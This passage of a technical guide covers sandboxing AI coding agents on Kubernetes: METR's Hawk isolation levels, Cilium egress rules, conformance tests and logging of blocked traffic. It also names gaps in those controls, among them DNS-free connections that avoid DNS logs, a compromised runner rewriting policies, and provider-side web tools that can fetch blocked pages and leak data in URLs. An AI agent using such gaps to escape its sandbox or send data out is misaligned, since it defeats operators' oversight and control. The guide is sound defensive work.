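      serviceAccountName: coding-agent
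      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      containers:
      - name: tools
        image: registry.example.com/coding-agent:1
```

`ClusterFirst`, the usual Kubernetes setting, sends lookups to the cluster's DNS. `deny-all` also blocks inbound traffic, so if users reach their sandboxes through the router, the operator needs an ingress rule for it. On GKE, the template also needs a non-root user, plus the node selector and toleration given in Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*.

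### Hawk's two levels and fixed blocks

Hawk builds on the Kubernetes sandbox for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for AI evaluations. The sandbox is a Helm chart that starts a set of pods for each sample. Its three settings for outbound access are `allowDomains`, `allowCIDR` and `allowEntities` (Cilium's named groups of destinations). Hawk converts these settings, or the equivalent lines in a Docker Compose file, into Cilium policies.

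A sandbox has no internet access unless somebody grants it. Hawk's two isolation levels differ in who can do so and in what else protects the sandbox:

| | `standard` | `strict` |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants network access | The task's author | The person who configures the evaluation |
| Usual runtime | runc | gVisor or a Nitro Sandbox |
| Privileges | The usual container defaults | No gaining of new privileges, and six capabilities left for root |
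| Non-root user | Optional | Optional |

The first row matters most when people run tasks written by someone else. At `standard`, a task can give itself full internet access with one line, `network_mode: bridge`. At `strict`, Hawk won't start a task configured for internet access if the evaluation allows none. It also won't start a task if the cluster has no hardened runtime, rather than fall back to a weaker sandbox. GPU tasks are an exception that the user has to request with `allow_gpu`, and their containers run directly on the node's kernel.

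Some blocks apply at both levels. A cluster-wide Cilium policy stops sandboxes from reaching the main subnet of the company's private cloud network, the metadata endpoint and the EKS Pod Identity address. The policy selects pods by namespace, so changing a pod's labels doesn't exempt it. Separate rules stop each sample's pods from connecting to another sample's pods.

METR warns that these last rules filter only the sandbox's outbound traffic, and that the namespace the sandboxes share is not a security boundary. An internal database in the same cluster should therefore have its own ingress policy. The blocks also apply only when the sandbox runs on Kubernetes. If somebody runs the same task locally in Docker, Docker's network rules apply instead of Cilium's.

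Like `agent-pods`, Hawk's own admission policy checks the finished pod, but it lists every field that a pod may contain. A pod that uses a field from a new Kubernetes version fails the check until a developer reviews that field. This list takes more maintenance than a list of forbidden settings, but by default it blocks new ways to weaken a pod.

METR acknowledges that the policy doesn't protect against a compromised runner, which can change the Cilium policies in its own namespace. Whatever program starts the coding agent's pods creates the same weakness in that deployment.

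### Five results from AWS's conformance test

Having these configurations in place isn't evidence that a particular cluster enforces them. METR says Hawk doesn't yet probe its sandboxes before a run, so somebody has to test each deployment from inside the agent pod.

The test script in AWS Labs' reference deployment, `conformance.sh`, checks for five results:

| Step | Expected result |
|---|---|
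| Install a package from PyPI | Succeeds |
| Call a model through Amazon Bedrock | Succeeds |
| Run a short piece of code | Succeeds |
| Reach a domain name that isn't on the list | Blocked |
| Connect to an IP address that isn't on the list | Blocked |

The test needs both successful and blocked connections. If the network were down, the two steps that expect a blocked connection would still pass, and only a successful install and model call rule that out. Those two steps are also the only ones that would fail if the policy had no effect, since the first three would pass without it.

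The five results provide little evidence about the runtime. EKS Auto Mode can't run gVisor, so the script starts the sample agent under runc there, and the expected outcomes are the same. The sample agent also doesn't try to escape. The steps don't cover the metadata endpoint, other pods, the Kubernetes API or an upload to an allowed host.

An operator could extend the test for the coding agent by running these commands with `kubectl exec`:

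| Command in the agent pod | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `git clone` from github.com | Succeeds |
| `pip install requests` | Succeeds |
| `curl https://example.com` | Name error |
| `curl -k https://` followed by a public IP address | Timeout |
| `dig @8.8.8.8 github.com` | Timeout |
| `curl http://169.254.169.254/` | Timeout |
| `curl -k https://$KUBERNETES_SERVICE_HOST` | Timeout |
| `ls /var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount` | No such directory |
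| `uname -r` | A gVisor kernel version |

The operator should compare each timeout with the result from an unrestricted pod. They should run the commands in the agent's real image, since a different image might use another DNS client, and repeat them after an upgrade of the cluster, network plugin or nodes.

Tests of the runtime are easy to misread. Under gVisor, `uname -r` returns `4.19.0-gvisor` in METR's example. A program in that sandbox can also create a user namespace and write to a file that normally controls the kernel, but these are gVisor's own imitations of kernel features, and using them doesn't affect the node. Both actions fail in Hawk's ordinary containers, so a tester might wrongly conclude that gVisor is the weaker of the two. METR advises testers to judge whether code reached the host, not whether a dangerous-looking feature is present.

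Reading the configuration is a useful second check. METR tells operators to generate a task's final settings before a sensitive run and look for hosts they didn't intend to allow. However, when Hawk uses its egress proxy, `allowDomains` is empty because the permitted hosts are in a separate proxy policy. An operator who checked only the sandbox's settings could wrongly conclude that the sandbox has no internet access.

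### Refused lookups and dropped connections

The two blocked steps in the AWS test are logged in different places. When the agent asks for an unlisted name, the DNS proxy refuses to resolve it. Without an address, the agent never sends a connection packet, so the attempt doesn't appear in a connection log. The refusal is recorded in the DNS proxy's log, which AWS Labs filters with `--type l7`.

When the agent connects directly to an IP address, it makes no DNS lookup that could be refused. Cilium's eBPF code drops the first packet, and the program waits until the connection times out. The attempt appears in Hubble, Cilium's tool for viewing network traffic, but not in the DNS log. On EKS Auto Mode, AWS's network policy agent produces both the traffic and DNS records.

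An operator who checks only dropped connections could miss an agent that tries forty unlisted hostnames, while one who checks only DNS queries would miss a script that avoids DNS, which is arguably more worrying.

The policy also determines which log records a blocked attempt. In Cilium, the policy's `dns` section controls which lookups are refused, although AWS Labs attributes the refused lookup to `toFQDNs`. Agent Sandbox's demonstration with two teams allows every lookup, so when team B tries to reach github.com, the name resolves and the attempt is logged as a dropped connection. Under the coding agent's strict list, the lookup itself would be refused.

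Agent Sandbox includes an alert for this demonstration, based on a query that counts blocked traffic by sandbox and destination:

```
sum by (source, destination) (
  rate(hubble_policy_verdicts_total{
    action="dropped", direction="egress"}[5m])
)
```

An empty graph may mean that nothing was blocked or that nothing was recorded. In that example, metrics collectors that started before Cilium could lose their connection to the Kubernetes API until someone restarted them. The alert also reaches nobody until the operator sets up a destination. The best check is to deliberately cause one refused lookup and one dropped connection and confirm that someone receives an alert for each.

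### Audit mode and changes during a run

A new admission rule can break legitimate workloads, so operators often start by recording violations without blocking them. For the `agent-pods` rule, that means changing one line in the binding:

```yaml
  validationActions: [Warn, Audit]
```

Kubernetes then accepts a pod that breaks the rule, warns whoever submitted it and records the violation in the audit log. The operator can switch back to `Deny` once ordinary agent runs produce no warnings. Untrusted code should not run until then, because the rule doesn't block any pods.

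The audit log covers only new requests, not pods that were already running. If the policy also checks updates, as Hawk's does, METR suggests resubmitting each existing pod to the API as an unchanged update in dry-run mode to produce the warnings.

Such a policy can also block cleanup. Kubernetes often has to update a pod before it can finish deleting the pod. If the pod breaks the new rule, the API rejects that update too, and the job or the whole namespace can get stuck. METR advises operators to remove these pods before turning on enforcement. `agent-pods` avoids the problem by checking only new pods.

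Network rules need more care because Cilium's audit mode stops the default deny from blocking traffic. The mode can cover a single pod or every pod on a node. It is safer to keep the default deny, run a task with trusted code and allow the hosts that the task needs.

When an operator tightens a network rule during a run, some plugins don't close connections that are already open. Sprites' *Network Policy*, however, says that its hosted sandbox service, which doesn't expose Kubernetes policies, cuts existing connections to a newly blocked domain. An operator can test a plugin by starting a slow download in the agent pod, removing the download's host from the policy and watching whether the download stops.

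When a pod's traffic goes through an egress proxy, the proxy itself has to close any connection that its new rules forbid. Changing the network policy isn't enough, because the pod's connection to the proxy remains allowed. If an agent is misbehaving and nobody has tested whether the proxy closes these connections, deleting the pod is the quickest safe response.

### When a protection is missing without an error

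Several of the failures above leave the agent working normally. Flannel ignores network policies, Agent Sandbox's default can cancel an FQDN allowlist, and a pod that doesn't specify a runtime usually gets runc. In each case, the agent has more access than intended, so its task succeeds and nobody investigates.

A policy can also exist and work correctly but select no pods. While vicentefb was developing Agent Sandbox's default policy, the warm pool and the policy used different labels, so the policy left pods waiting in the pool unprotected. `kubectl get networkpolicy` would still have listed the policy, but a connection test from a waiting pod would have found the problem.

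Sandboxes inside the pod can disappear in the same way. Changing the container image could remove GitLab's sandbox, and a missing package can remove Claude Code's unless the operator has set `failIfUnavailable`. Operators should turn on such settings wherever a tool offers them, because a failed run is easier to notice than a missing sandbox.

Tools that run on a model provider's servers leave another gap, which no test from inside the pod would reveal. Some providers offer web search, web fetching and code execution this way, and the cluster's network rules don't cover what those servers do. The coding agent is allowed to connect to api.anthropic.com, so it could ask one of these tools to open a page that its own pod can't reach, and could send data out by putting it in the page's address.

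METR tells users to treat such web tools as network access and to leave them off for high-risk evaluations. At `strict`, Hawk's operators can have its model gateway reject requests that use them, but only for evaluations with restricted credentials. For the coding agent, an egress proxy can do the same by reading the body of each model request and refusing any that turns on a web tool.
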